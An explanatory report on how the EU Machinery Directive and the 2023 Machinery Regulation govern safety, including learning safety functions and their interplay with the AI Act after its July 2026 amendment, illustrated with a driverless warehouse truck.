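# The EU Machinery Directive and Machinery Regulation as a precedent for AI safety law

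## How the 2006 Machinery Directive regulates safety

The Machinery Directive is the European Union law on the safety of machines. It requires manufacturers to show that a machine is safe before it goes on sale. According to the European Parliament's summary *Machinery. Recast*, it covers products from handheld power tools to tower cranes. The current version, *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), has applied since 29 December 2009, and a new Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. The EU built its later AI Act on the same legal template, so machinery law provides a long record of how that template works on an older and better understood kind of hazard.

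The Machinery Directive follows the "New Approach", which European governments adopted in 1985 after trying to agree on detailed technical rules product by product. Under this approach, legislation sets only the safety goals, and private standards bodies work out the engineering. The first Machinery Directive dates from 1989, and amendments in the 1990s extended it to safety components and to machines that lift people. The 2006 text made no radical changes, according to the European Commission's non-binding *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024). In 2008 the EU updated the New Approach into the New Legislative Framework, a common template for product laws that combines essential requirements, standards, conformity assessment, CE marking and market surveillance.

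### From risk assessment to CE marking

Annex I of the Directive contains the essential health and safety requirements, which set binding goals for design and construction but leave the technical solution open. For example, a fault in the hardware or software of a control system must not lead to a hazardous situation, but the designer can choose whether to prevent this with a second processor, a mechanical brake or something else. Most requirements apply only if the machine has the hazard in question, so the manufacturer must first do a risk assessment to find out which ones to meet.

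The assessment begins with the limits of the machine. These include its intended use, with figures such as the heaviest load or the steepest slope, and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use contrary to the instructions that results from predictable human behaviour. Past accidents and ordinary knowledge of people make some misuse predictable, though the manufacturer need not anticipate every possible abuse. The European Commission's Guide gives examples of such behaviour, including losing concentration, taking the easiest way through a task, and keeping a machine running at all costs under pressure from others. Two people might work a press designed for one, for instance, or a crane driver might leave the stabilisers folded.

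Next the manufacturer identifies the hazards and estimates the risk from each, combining the severity of the possible injury with its probability. The Directive fixes the order in which the manufacturer must deal with risks, but sets no numerical limit above which a risk is too high. The manufacturer must first make the design itself safer, for example by using a non-flammable hydraulic fluid, lowering the top speed, or putting a maintenance point at ground level so that nobody has to climb. Where design cannot remove the risk, the manufacturer adds guards, which are physical barriers, or protective devices, such as light curtains that stop the machine when somebody reaches in. Warnings, training and advice on protective clothing come last, for any remaining risk. The manufacturer must exhaust the possibilities at each step before moving to the next, so a warning label cannot replace a feasible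 guard. Because any of these measures can create a new hazard, the manufacturer must then repeat the assessment.

A machine may fall short of a requirement if the state of the art does not allow it to comply in full, but the manufacturer must come as close as possible. The Guide interprets "state of the art" as the most effective means available at a reasonable cost. What is reasonable depends on the possible harm, so cost carries some weight when the risk is a minor injury but very little when it is death. The state of the art also changes over time, and a manufacturer still producing an old design must upgrade it when a better solution becomes affordable.

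How much risk may remain after protective measures are taken is still disputed. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk assessment, is under revision. In slides from April 2026, *ISO 12100 evolution and conflict with regulation* (2026), France objected to the draft's treatment of "tolerable risk" because manufacturers might use the concept to justify accepting risks they could have reduced. The concern seems fair, because the Directive sets an order of measures but no threshold, and a vague threshold in the standard could give manufacturers a reason to stop reducing risk too early.

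The remaining steps are mostly documentation. The manufacturer compiles a technical file with drawings, calculations, test results, the risk assessment, the protective measures and the remaining risks. Usually nobody has to approve this file in advance, but the manufacturer must be able to produce it for the authorities for at least ten years after making the last unit. If the manufacturer doesn't produce it after a reasoned request, that may be sufficient grounds for doubting that the machine conforms. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, which names the machine and the person responsible, and puts the CE marking on the product. *Standards and Safety* (Dassa, 2026) explains to engineers at the physics laboratory CERN that the manufacturer uses this marking to take responsibility for the product's compliance, though buyers sometimes mistake it for official approval. The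 manufacturer can then sell the machine throughout the EU, because no member state may obstruct the sale of a machine that complies.

All these duties fall due before "placing on the market", the moment when the manufacturer first makes the machine available in the EU.

### Standards and the presumption of conformity

A goal such as "no fault may lead to a hazardous situation" gives an engineer little guidance on what to build, so harmonised standards supply the technical detail. The Commission requests these standards, and the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write them through committees of experts nominated by the national standards bodies. After a public comment period, the national bodies hold a weighted vote on the draft. Once the Commission has cited the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a machine built to it has a presumption of conformity, which means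 that authorities must assume the machine meets the essential requirements the standard covers.

The standards come in three types. Type A standards, of which ISO 12100 is the main example, set out concepts and design principles for all machinery. Following them alone gives no presumption of conformity. Type B standards deal with one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard across many machines. Type C standards cover a single category of machine, such as mechanical presses or combine harvesters, and take precedence over the more general standards where they differ.

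In April 2026 there were about 800 harmonised standards under the Directive, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Of these, 49% were joint texts with ISO or IEC, the two global standards organisations, and the rest were purely European. Europe does not decide the content of the joint texts alone, although CEN and CENELEC still put each standard through their own adoption procedure.

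Standards are legally voluntary, so a manufacturer with a new idea may ignore them, but must then demonstrate that the idea is at least as safe as the standard solution. Dassa, writing mainly about the sister law on pressure equipment, points out that this requires extra documentation and work and makes the product more expensive. Most of the pressure to follow standards is therefore economic. A manufacturer can easily overlook the limits of the presumption of conformity. It applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and the manufacturer must still check that the hazards of the actual machine match those the committee had in mind.

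### Who checks the manufacturer

For most machines, the manufacturer alone carries out the conformity assessment before sale, using what the Directive calls internal checks, and certifies the result.

Annex IV of the Directive lists the exceptions in 23 entries. The Commission's Guide describes them as machines with a high risk factor or products with a critical protective function. Many are workshop machines that bring hands close to blades or moulds, such as hand-fed circular saws, metal presses and manually loaded plastics-moulding machines. The list also includes portable chainsaws, vehicle lifts and devices that detect the presence of people.

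Even for these products, the manufacturer can self-certify if it has followed harmonised standards in full and those standards cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work. There are two routes. In a type-examination, the manufacturer submits the technical file and a sample machine, and the notified body checks the machine against the file, carries out tests and issues a certificate for that model. Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves and then monitors the manufacturer's whole system for design, production and testing. A notified body that has helped to design a product should not assess it.

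Annex IV lists products by category, regardless of how new their technology is. A listed product with no adequate standard must go through a notified body. But the manufacturer of a machine outside Annex IV certifies it alone, even if the machine uses an untried technique that no standard covers.

### Correcting errors after sale

The directive relies heavily on manufacturers, so each member state has market surveillance authorities to catch mistakes. These authorities follow up complaints and accident reports and test samples of products, though the Commission said in 2026 that they were under-resourced. When they find a dangerous machine, they first tell the manufacturer to fix or withdraw it, and in serious cases to recall units already in use.

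If the manufacturer does not act, the safeguard clause in Article 11 of the Directive requires the member state to restrict the machine or take it off the market, even though it carries a CE marking. The state must notify the Commission and the other governments at once. The Commission then hears the parties and decides whether the measure was justified. If it was, the other member states must also protect people from the machine. Otherwise, the first state must lift the measure. The Commission can also order a ban on all machines with the same dangerous feature, as it did in 2012 for flail-type cutting attachments on hand-held brush cutters.

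Under Article 11, the notifying state must also say whether the machine failed the essential requirements, the manufacturer applied a standard wrongly, or the manufacturer did everything right but the standard itself was inadequate. In the third case, the remedy is a formal objection, which only a member state or the Commission can bring. If the objection succeeds, the Commission either withdraws the standard's citation in the Official Journal, which removes the presumption of conformity, or keeps the citation with a warning that removes the presumption only for the defective parts. In 2026 the Commission published such a warning for the garden shredder standard.

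A French objection to EN ISO 5395-3, the standard for ride-on lawnmowers, shows how slowly objections can proceed. The standard, ISO's *Garden equipment* (2013), covers mowers with a combustion engine and a seated operator, which are not on the Annex IV list. An amendment, CEN's *EN ISO 5395-3:2013/A1:2017* (2017), had already revised the provisions on structures that protect the driver in a rollover. France nonetheless argued before the Commission's expert group in April 2026 that the mowers could overturn, citing accident data. Other governments spoke of safety gaps and favoured stricter stability rules, though some wanted more discussion first, and some stakeholders said that the solutions were still under debate. The European Commission's minutes record no decision and say that the subject would stay on the agenda for the next meeting, tentatively in October. An objection does not by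 itself suspend the presumption of conformity, so manufacturers can keep building to the disputed standard and relying on it while the talks continue.

Objections can also force standard-writers to follow the order of risk reduction. Germany disputed EN 12525, the standard for front loaders on tractors, because a load can fall from the loader onto the cab. *Formal objection raised against safety standard EN 12525 "front loaders"*, by the industry association CEMA, reports that the German authorities complained that the standard contained no design requirement to prevent this, only organisational statements about the tractor.

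### A driverless truck in a warehouse

Suppose a company wants to sell a driverless truck to carry pallets around a warehouse. Its engineers first set out the truck's limits: a maximum load, a top speed, a level floor, and aisles shared with workers on foot. Foreseeable misuse includes people cutting across the truck's path and a shift manager covering a sensor because the truck keeps stopping. The worst hazard is the truck hitting someone or crushing them against a rack.

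Design comes first, so the engineers lower the top speed, round off the edges and leave enough clearance at the racks. A loaded truck can still injure a person, so they add a protective device, a conventional laser scanner that sweeps a beam across the floor ahead and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. If anything appears inside a preset zone, the scanner sends a stop command. The zone must be at least as long as the truck's stopping distance, which is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) for speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*. At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, the truck travels 1.2 metres before it stops, and the engineers add a margin.

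Annex I of the Directive also requires a protective device to remain fully effective or give a stop command, so a scanner with a dirty lens or a broken cable must stop the truck. The manufacturer must describe any remaining risks in the instructions, for instance that the beam sweeps at one height and may miss something hanging above it.

Driverless trucks are not in Annex IV, so the company can certify the truck without a notified body. If another firm sells the scanner separately, the scanner is a safety component and falls under the Annex IV entry for devices that detect people. It can then face a stricter procedure than the truck, because its maker needs a notified body unless the scanner fully follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

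The engineers can do all of this before the first sale because the truck in the warehouse will behave like the one in the technical file. The Directive never states this assumption, but many of its rules depend on it. The declaration of conformity covers the machine only "in the state in which it was placed on the market", and excludes anything the final user later adds or does to it. A type-examination certificate covers one representative model, and its holder must report every modification to the notified body, which decides whether the certificate remains valid. The Directive does allow for machines that age or can be adjusted. Manufacturers must plan for wear and maintenance over the whole foreseeable lifetime, and Annex I rules out only uncontrolled changes in a machine's parameters that could create a hazard. But an engineer can list wear and adjustments in advance. If the scanner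 instead recognised people with a model that kept learning after delivery, the tests in the file would describe its behaviour on the day of sale, and the Directive has no procedure for assessing what it learned afterwards.

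## The 2023 Machinery Regulation and self-evolving behaviour

The Commission had this problem in mind when it set out to replace the Directive. In 2018 it had evaluated the Directive and concluded that it worked reasonably well, although some provisions were unclear and enforcement was weak. New technology soon gave the Commission a stronger reason to act, and in February 2020 it reported that EU product-safety law, including the Directive, had gaps concerning artificial intelligence, connected devices and robotics. It then raised five concerns in its impact assessment for a new machinery law. More and more robots were working beside people. Connected machines created new risks. Software updates could change how a machine behaved after sale. Manufacturers might be unable to assess all the risks of a machine-learning system before selling it. Finally, the Directive's requirements for moving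 machines were based on there being a driver, so none covered driverless machines under remote supervision.

The Commission proposed the Regulation in April 2021. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, informally agreed on a text in December 2022, according to European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery*. The EU published it in June 2023. The Regulation moved the essential health and safety requirements from Annex I of the Directive to its own Annex III, and the list of products subject to stricter procedures from the Directive's Annex IV to its own Annex I.

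### Which learning systems need a notified body

The April 2021 proposal put all software that performs safety functions, including AI systems, on the list of high-risk products, along with machines that contain such AI systems. Every product on that list would have needed a notified body, whether or not its software could learn. The final list, in Annex I of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), instead names systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and does not use the term AI.

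The consolidated text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. On the warehouse truck, stopping for a person is a safety function, but choosing the quickest route to a rack is not, so a route planner that learns is not on the list.

In Part A of the Regulation's Annex I, item 5 covers these systems when they are sold separately as safety components, and item 6 covers them when a manufacturer builds them into its own machine. In recital 54, the legislators justify the entries by citing the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data, which might make harm both more likely and more severe.

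Article 25 requires manufacturers to use a notified body for everything in Part A, even if they have followed every harmonised standard. They can choose between type-examination, full quality assurance and unit verification, in which the notified body examines an individual machine. The other four entries in Part A are mechanical products such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated nail guns. Most of the Directive's old list, including saws, presses and devices that detect people, is now in Part B, where manufacturers can still self-certify on much the same terms as before.

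The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) advises that, under item 6, the notified body should assess only the embedded system, not the whole machine. According to recital 54, if a manufacturer buys a learning component that is already certified, the machine does not need another certificate just because it contains that component.

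The Regulation also makes novelty a ground for stricter treatment, which the Directive's list did not. The Commission must place a category with a serious inherent risk in Part A if, for example, no harmonised standards cover it or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. But the Commission relies heavily on past accidents to judge whether the risk is serious, and a new technology has few of those. The data are also incomplete, as nine member states had still not submitted theirs in November 2025, according to the construction-equipment association CECE's *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting* (2025).

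### Requirements for machines that change after sale

Annex III of the Regulation requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards that could arise during the machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, if the manufacturer can foresee them at the time of sale. Recital 32 adds software updates that the manufacturer already plans.

Section 1.2.1 of the same annex deals with control systems. Every manufacturer must set limits for the safety functions, and must prevent the machine or its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. If the machine has self-evolving behaviour and works with some autonomy, three further duties apply:

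- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must record data on the safety-related decisions of its software, and the data must remain available for one year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

All machines also need, where relevant, a separate log that tracks interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. Both sets of records serve only to show an authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine complies. Section 1.2.1 does not require anyone to study them for early signs of problems.

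Section 1.1.9 covers what the Regulation calls corruption, whether accidental or caused by hacking. Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard, and the manufacturer must protect any software and data on which compliance depends, presumably including a trained model's learned parameters. The machine must also identify the safety software it is running and record evidence of any change to it, even a legitimate one.

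The Regulation adds specific rules for driverless machines. They must either work inside a protected zone or detect people and obstacles nearby, and some must do both. Where relevant, they must also have a supervisory function, through which a person receives alerts and can remotely stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, before giving these orders, but need not watch constantly. The machine must not operate when the supervisory function is off. The supervisor is only an additional safeguard, because the control system must still perform the safety functions by itself.

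A "substantial modification" is a physical or digital change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. A business that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties and must carry out a new conformity assessment of the affected part.

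This definition fits a new robot arm better than new training data. Suppose a warehouse operator retrains a detector without the manufacturer's involvement and it starts failing to detect people. The risk has increased, but the change may fall outside the definition if the remedy is to retrain the model again and no new guard is necessary.

### The truck with a trained detector

The company might then replace the truck's laser scanner with a camera and a person detector, a model trained on labelled images to recognise people. The detector can distinguish a worker from a stray box and covers the area above the scanner's beam. But it can also miss somebody whose posture or clothing was rare in its training images, even when the lens is clean and the cables are intact. Fault detection would not catch this failure, which is the most important one.

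The engineers must estimate how often the detector misses a person. If the truck meets people 200 times a day and the detector misses one person in 10,000, it will miss somebody about once every 50 days. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than that, the engineers need roughly 30,000 independent test encounters without a miss, since 0.9999 to the power of 30,000 is about 0.05. Those encounters must also resemble the ones in the warehouse. The Regulation sets no acceptable miss rate, but Annex IV requires the technical file to describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations, its data and how the company developed and tested it.

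#### If the detector keeps learning

Suppose the truck updates its detector every night from the images it collected that day. Item 6 plainly applies, so a notified body must assess the detector before sale. The company must also work out how the learning could change the detector. For example, the model might get worse at recognising crouching people after months in which nobody crouches in an aisle.

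Almost any update to a person detector could in principle cause it to miss someone, so a strict reading of the ban on hazardous changes in Section 1.2.1 leaves very little room for learning inside a safety function. The company could keep a fixed detector and let the learning model only add stops, so that the truck halts if either of them detects a person. Alternatively, it could test each new version before the truck uses it. But it would have to do that every night, and if it reused the same 30,000 encounters, some bad versions would eventually pass by luck.

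The truck must also stay within its mapped aisles and keep its decision records for a year, and the company needs a way to correct it, such as by restoring an earlier version of the model. Because the manufacturer planned the learning, the nightly updates are not substantial modifications and do not trigger a new assessment under that rule. A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years, so the notified body would eventually review the truck again. The Regulation thus fills part of the gap that the Directive left. It requires an assessment of how the machine will learn and limits on the result, but no regular outside check on what the machine has learned.

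#### If the company freezes the detector

If the company freezes the model before delivery, every truck runs the version that the engineers tested, so the old approach works much better. The company must still do the full risk assessment, protect the software, log new versions and provide any supervisory function.

If the frozen detector counts as self-evolving, a notified body must assess it and the truck must keep records of its safety decisions for a year. If it does not, the truck is outside the Regulation's Annex I and the company certifies it alone, even if the detector is untried. The record-keeping duty does not apply either, so after an accident investigators might find no record of what the detector picked up.

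The question matters less if another firm sells the detector separately. Like a separately sold scanner, the detector would then fall under Part B as a device that detects people, so its maker would need a notified body unless harmonised standards covered it fully. Such standards seem unlikely soon. At the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the representative of CEN and CENELEC knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and added that few machines appeared to use AI-based safety systems.

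### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers far more than many technologists would assume, but as a testing and certification company it has an interest in a broad reading.

The plain meaning of "self-evolving" supports leaving frozen models out, because a model whose parameters never change after delivery does not evolve. Elsewhere in the Regulation, "evolution" refers to change over time, as in the duty to assess the machine's intended evolution during its life. Recital 12 describes machines that learn new actions and become more autonomous. If every trained model counted, "self-evolving" would add almost nothing to "machine learning", and the legislators could have listed all safety functions that use machine learning.

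The drafting history weakly supports the same conclusion. The legislators replaced a broad reference to AI with a narrower phrase, so they evidently wanted to exclude something, but that may only have been software with hand-written rules, which the Commission's 2021 definition of AI covered.

Both sides can cite recital 55, which exempts "software incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen detector can no longer learn, so it seems to meet the first condition. But it learned to recognise people from data and was not programmed to do so in the ordinary sense. If software must meet both conditions, a trained detector may not qualify for the exemption.

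The best argument for including frozen models is the rule's purpose. Two of the four characteristics in recital 54, dependence on data and opacity, apply to a frozen detector as much as to one that is still learning. An engineer cannot find the postures a frozen detector will miss by reading its parameters. The reasons for putting a category in Part A, a lack of standards and uncertain risk assessment methods, also apply to frozen models.

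A manufacturer could sell a truck with a frozen model and replace the model every month with a retrained one. The truck's behaviour would then change a great deal, even though the truck never learns by itself. Leaving this truck out of Part A looks odd if the concern is change after sale. But the manufacturer can test each version before releasing it, which is much harder when each truck learns on its own.

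The wording alone better supports excluding frozen models, but EU courts also consider a law's purpose, which here favours including them. The Commission can offer guidance, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, as the Commission told its expert group in April 2025.

### The request for a delay

In September 2025 four industry associations asked the Commission to postpone some of the Regulation's requirements. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, identifies them in *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* as CECE (construction equipment), CECIMO (machine tools), EGMF (garden equipment) and FEM (materials-handling equipment). In their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), they asked that items 5 and 6 apply no earlier than 24 months after the Commission's application guide had settled how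 to interpret them. They argued that safety functions are built deep into a machine's architecture, so manufacturers need to know early in the design which products require a notified body. They also warned that authorities and notified bodies in different countries might interpret the rules differently. They asked to delay the cybersecurity requirements until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, takes full effect.

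The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed both requests in November 2025. It argued that notified bodies can carry out assessments without harmonised standards, because their accreditation can rest on a review of their procedures, the competence of their staff and trials on test models. It also objected to tying a legal duty to an unfinished and non-binding guide, since nobody could say when the delay would end. Later events supported that objection. The guide had still not settled the question in November 2026, so the 24 months would not have begun and the rules could not have applied before late 2028.

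ETUC's claim that Annex I of the Regulation is already clear was less convincing. It described the entries as covering machines that use AI for a safety function, which assumes an answer to the question of whether they cover frozen models. The industry paper was no more precise. It referred to the "notion of AI system" in items 5 and 6, although neither item contains the term.

The associations soon dropped the AI request. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), dated 20 January, mentioned only the cybersecurity rules, as did the updated *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) in February. The associations gave no reason. IBF Solutions suggests that they may have hoped to improve their chances of postponing the cybersecurity rules, but in April 2026 the European Commission said it foresaw no delay to those rules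 either.

### The unfinished guide

The Commission's guide to the Regulation is meant to clarify such questions with examples. Work on the guide began in early 2025, and a subgroup of 41 members took on AI safety functions and software. According to the Machinery Experts Group's *Machinery Regulation Editorial Group* (2025), three teams were to produce draft texts by 12 January 2026.

Ten months after that deadline, the editorial group had still not fully agreed on the draft about AI safety functions, and the text on autonomous mobile machines was also unfinished. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026. They cover protection against corruption and parts of the control-system rules, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The Commission still planned to publish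 the whole guide by the end of 2026.

The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. According to Certifico, the Official Journal originally printed the date as 14 January and later corrected it. Dealers can keep selling machines that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market under the Directive before the Regulation applies. Old type-examination certificates also remain valid until they expire, but according to the Commission's April 2026 minutes, they do not exempt a product from the new requirements. If such a product has a self-evolving safety function, its manufacturer needs a supplementary certificate for that function from a notified body.

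## Machinery under the AI Act, from 2021 to the July 2026 amendment

In April 2021, the Commission proposed both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force on 1 August 2024. The AI Act's main safety requirements apply to "high-risk AI systems". Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. Article 6(1) deals with AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including machines.

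### The two conditions in Article 6(1)

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require a third party, normally a notified body, to assess the product before sale.

Under the AI Act, a part is a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. Machinery law uses the term only for parts that a company sells separately and that the machine does not strictly need in order to work. The truck's built-in person detector is therefore a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only the AI Act's definition applies to Article 6(1).

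The requirement of an outside assessment is harder to apply. Products in Part A of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I clearly meet it. It is doubtful whether the law "requires" an outside assessment for Part B products, since manufacturers that follow harmonised standards don't need one. The draft guidelines treat Part B products as meeting the requirement anyway. The European Commission reasons that manufacturers may choose the procedure but should not be able to choose the risk class, and it cites a recital in the 2025 Toy Safety Regulation that applies this principle to toys. The July 2026 amendment supports the same reading. Under the new Article 43(3) of the AI Act, manufacturers keep any option to rely on standards even when their products are high-risk, a rule that would be pointless if products with that option could never be high-risk.

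The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and consulted on them until 23 July. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), but none seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

### How a machinery term decides the AI Act class

The AI Act relies on the lists in the Machinery Regulation to determine how dangerous a machine is and has no test of its own, so the dispute over "self-evolving" behaviour affects both laws.

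The truck's built-in detector is high-risk if it keeps learning. A frozen detector is high-risk only if it counts as self-evolving, even though it is a safety component and someone could die if it fails to detect them.

Whether a detector is high-risk also depends on the machine it is built into. Under the draft guidelines, a frozen detector in a metal press would be high-risk because presses are in Part B. The same detector would be high-risk if its maker sold it separately as a device that detects people. But the truck is in neither Part A nor Part B, so a frozen detector built into it could avoid being classed as high-risk. This difference has no obvious safety reason.

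The draft guidelines refer back to machinery law on the meaning of "self-evolving" instead of interpreting the term. IBF Solutions had expected the Commission's consultation on the AI Act to influence how people read Annex I of the Machinery Regulation.

### One assessment under the 2024 design

The AI Act's Annex I has two sections. Section A lists laws that follow the New Legislative Framework, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. Section B lists laws on cars, aircraft, trains and other products that mostly have their own approval systems. In 2024 the legislators put machinery in Section A, so the Act's high-risk requirements would apply to it directly.

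Those requirements, in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For the truck, the rules on data would have added the most. The company would have had to check that its training and test images were good enough for the intended use, for example that they showed enough people crouching or wearing unusual clothing. Other articles would have required it to run a quality management system, monitor the detector after sale and report serious incidents.

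The legislators wanted to avoid two separate procedures. Under Article 43(3), a notified body would have checked the AI Act's requirements as part of the machinery assessment. The manufacturer could also have combined its risk assessments and signed a single declaration of conformity. A manufacturer of a Part B product could have certified it without a notified body, but only if it had followed harmonised standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, that covered the requirements of both laws. Notified bodies for machinery would also have needed a designation under the AI Act, to show that they could assess the relevant type of AI.

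### How the Digital Omnibus moved machinery

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly to postpone the high-risk duties because the standards and national authorities were not ready. The negotiators later agreed to take machinery out of Section A, so the title of the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), names the Machinery Regulation, which the proposal's title did not.

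Parts of the machinery industry had lobbied for simpler compliance, according to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026). Ståhl and Romani speak for the trade union confederation ETUC, which opposed the move. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplicate paperwork, and that splitting AI safety rules between laws would create an avoidable risk for workers.

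The European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments to the Omnibus proposal on 26 March. Talks between Parliament and the Council broke down on 28 April. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing reports by the privacy association IAPP, attributes the failure to a dispute over merging AI Act duties into product laws, including those on machinery and toys, and not to the postponement of the deadlines. The negotiators reached a deal in May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

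Only machinery moved to Section B, while the other eleven entries stayed in Section A. Manufacturers of the products those entries cover may still get some relief, because the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where a product law already gives equal or better protection, so that the matching AI Act duties can be limited. This looks like a compromise between a general carve-out and none.

The official reasons for singling out machinery are weak. Recital 42 of the Omnibus cites possible overlaps with the AI Act and the "specific nature" of the sector. But recital 37 describes the AI Act as complementing the product laws without duplicating them, which is close to ETUC's argument. A better reason might be that the Machinery Regulation, unlike the older law on lifts, already had its own rules for learning systems.

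### What the amended law requires

Under Article 2(2) of the AI Act, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 now apply in full to high-risk AI in machines. Articles 102 to 110 amend other EU laws, Article 111 contains transitional rules, and Article 112 covers reviews of the Act. Article 60a lets member states allow companies to test such systems in real conditions before sale, under a plan agreed with the authorities. This could help the truck's engineers collect the thousands of realistic encounters they need. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test programmes (regulatory sandboxes), also apply, but only to the extent that machinery law has incorporated the high-risk requirements.

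The detector can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but that status no longer triggers the AI Act's requirements. It now determines which systems the Commission must cover in new machinery rules.

The Omnibus also clarifies what a safety component is. Under the new Article 3(14), a component performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. A component also qualifies if its failure would endanger them. Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. Article 2(2) does not mention these two paragraphs, but they explain a term in Article 6(1), so they presumably apply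 to machinery too.

Ståhl and Romani fear that narrowing the definition further could exclude AI-supported braking. The current text covers it, because emergency braking is meant to prevent injuries and its failure can cause them.

#### The delegated acts

To replace the requirements that no longer apply directly, the Commission must adopt delegated acts, which are binding measures that amend parts of a law under a power in that law. Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation now requires it to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation's Annex III. The additions must reflect the relevant requirements in:

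- Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act
- Article 17, on quality management
- Article 19, on keeping automatically generated logs
- Article 72, on monitoring after sale
- Article 73, on reporting serious incidents

The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act, and the delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

This instruction is stronger than the one for aviation, also in Section B. For aviation, the Commission only has to take the Chapter III, Section 2 requirements into account when it adopts certain rules. But the words "reflect" and "relevant" still give the Commission some discretion over machinery. Articles 17, 72 and 73 also fit awkwardly into an annex about the design and construction of machines, because they regulate how a company works, in some cases for years after a sale. If the Commission carries them over in full, machinery law will gain some of the continuing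 supervision it lacks for a detector that learns every night.

Until there are AI standards under machinery law, a new Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation lets manufacturers use the AI Act's standards. A high-risk system that follows them is presumed to conform to the Machinery Regulation's requirements "as regards high-risk AI systems". Annex III will contain no requirements specifically for these systems until the delegated acts apply, so for now the presumption covers little. There are also few standards to use, with only one, on quality management, published by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

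#### What the Commission need not carry over

The Commission's instructions omit several AI Act duties, most importantly those in Article 26 for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. Under the 2024 design, the warehouse operator would have had to follow a high-risk detector's instructions for use, assign trained people to oversee it, watch for problems and keep its logs for at least six months. It would also have had to tell workers and their representatives before introducing the system. Employers still have general duties under EU workplace-safety law, but the delegated acts need not recreate the specific duties in Article 26.

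Article 25 is not on the list either. It requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the buyer will get. If the truck manufacturer buys its detector's model from another company, it may not be able to examine the training data without the supplier's help.

The AI Act's fines for high-risk systems, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches, do not carry over to the Machinery Regulation, which leaves penalties to the member states. The new requirements must concern health and safety, whereas the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. A detector that misses people with dark skin more often than others would still be a safety problem, but bias that causes no physical danger might no longer be covered.

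### Three systems on the truck

The amendment changes little about which systems are high-risk. Its main effect is to change which law sets the requirements for them.

The person detector is the clearest safety component. The European Commission's draft guidelines give almost the same example, a vision system that stops or slows a robot when somebody enters its cell. A detector that keeps learning, or that its maker sells separately, was high-risk before the amendment and still is, but its requirements will now come from the delegated acts. Whether a frozen, built-in detector is high-risk is as uncertain as before.

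The route optimiser has no safety function, because the company intends it to save time. It could still qualify as a safety component if its failure would be dangerous. The draft guidelines give the example of a system that improves combustion in a household gas appliance, which is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. A bad route for the truck normally only wastes time, because a separate system stops the truck for people. The optimiser is not high-risk either before or after the amendment.

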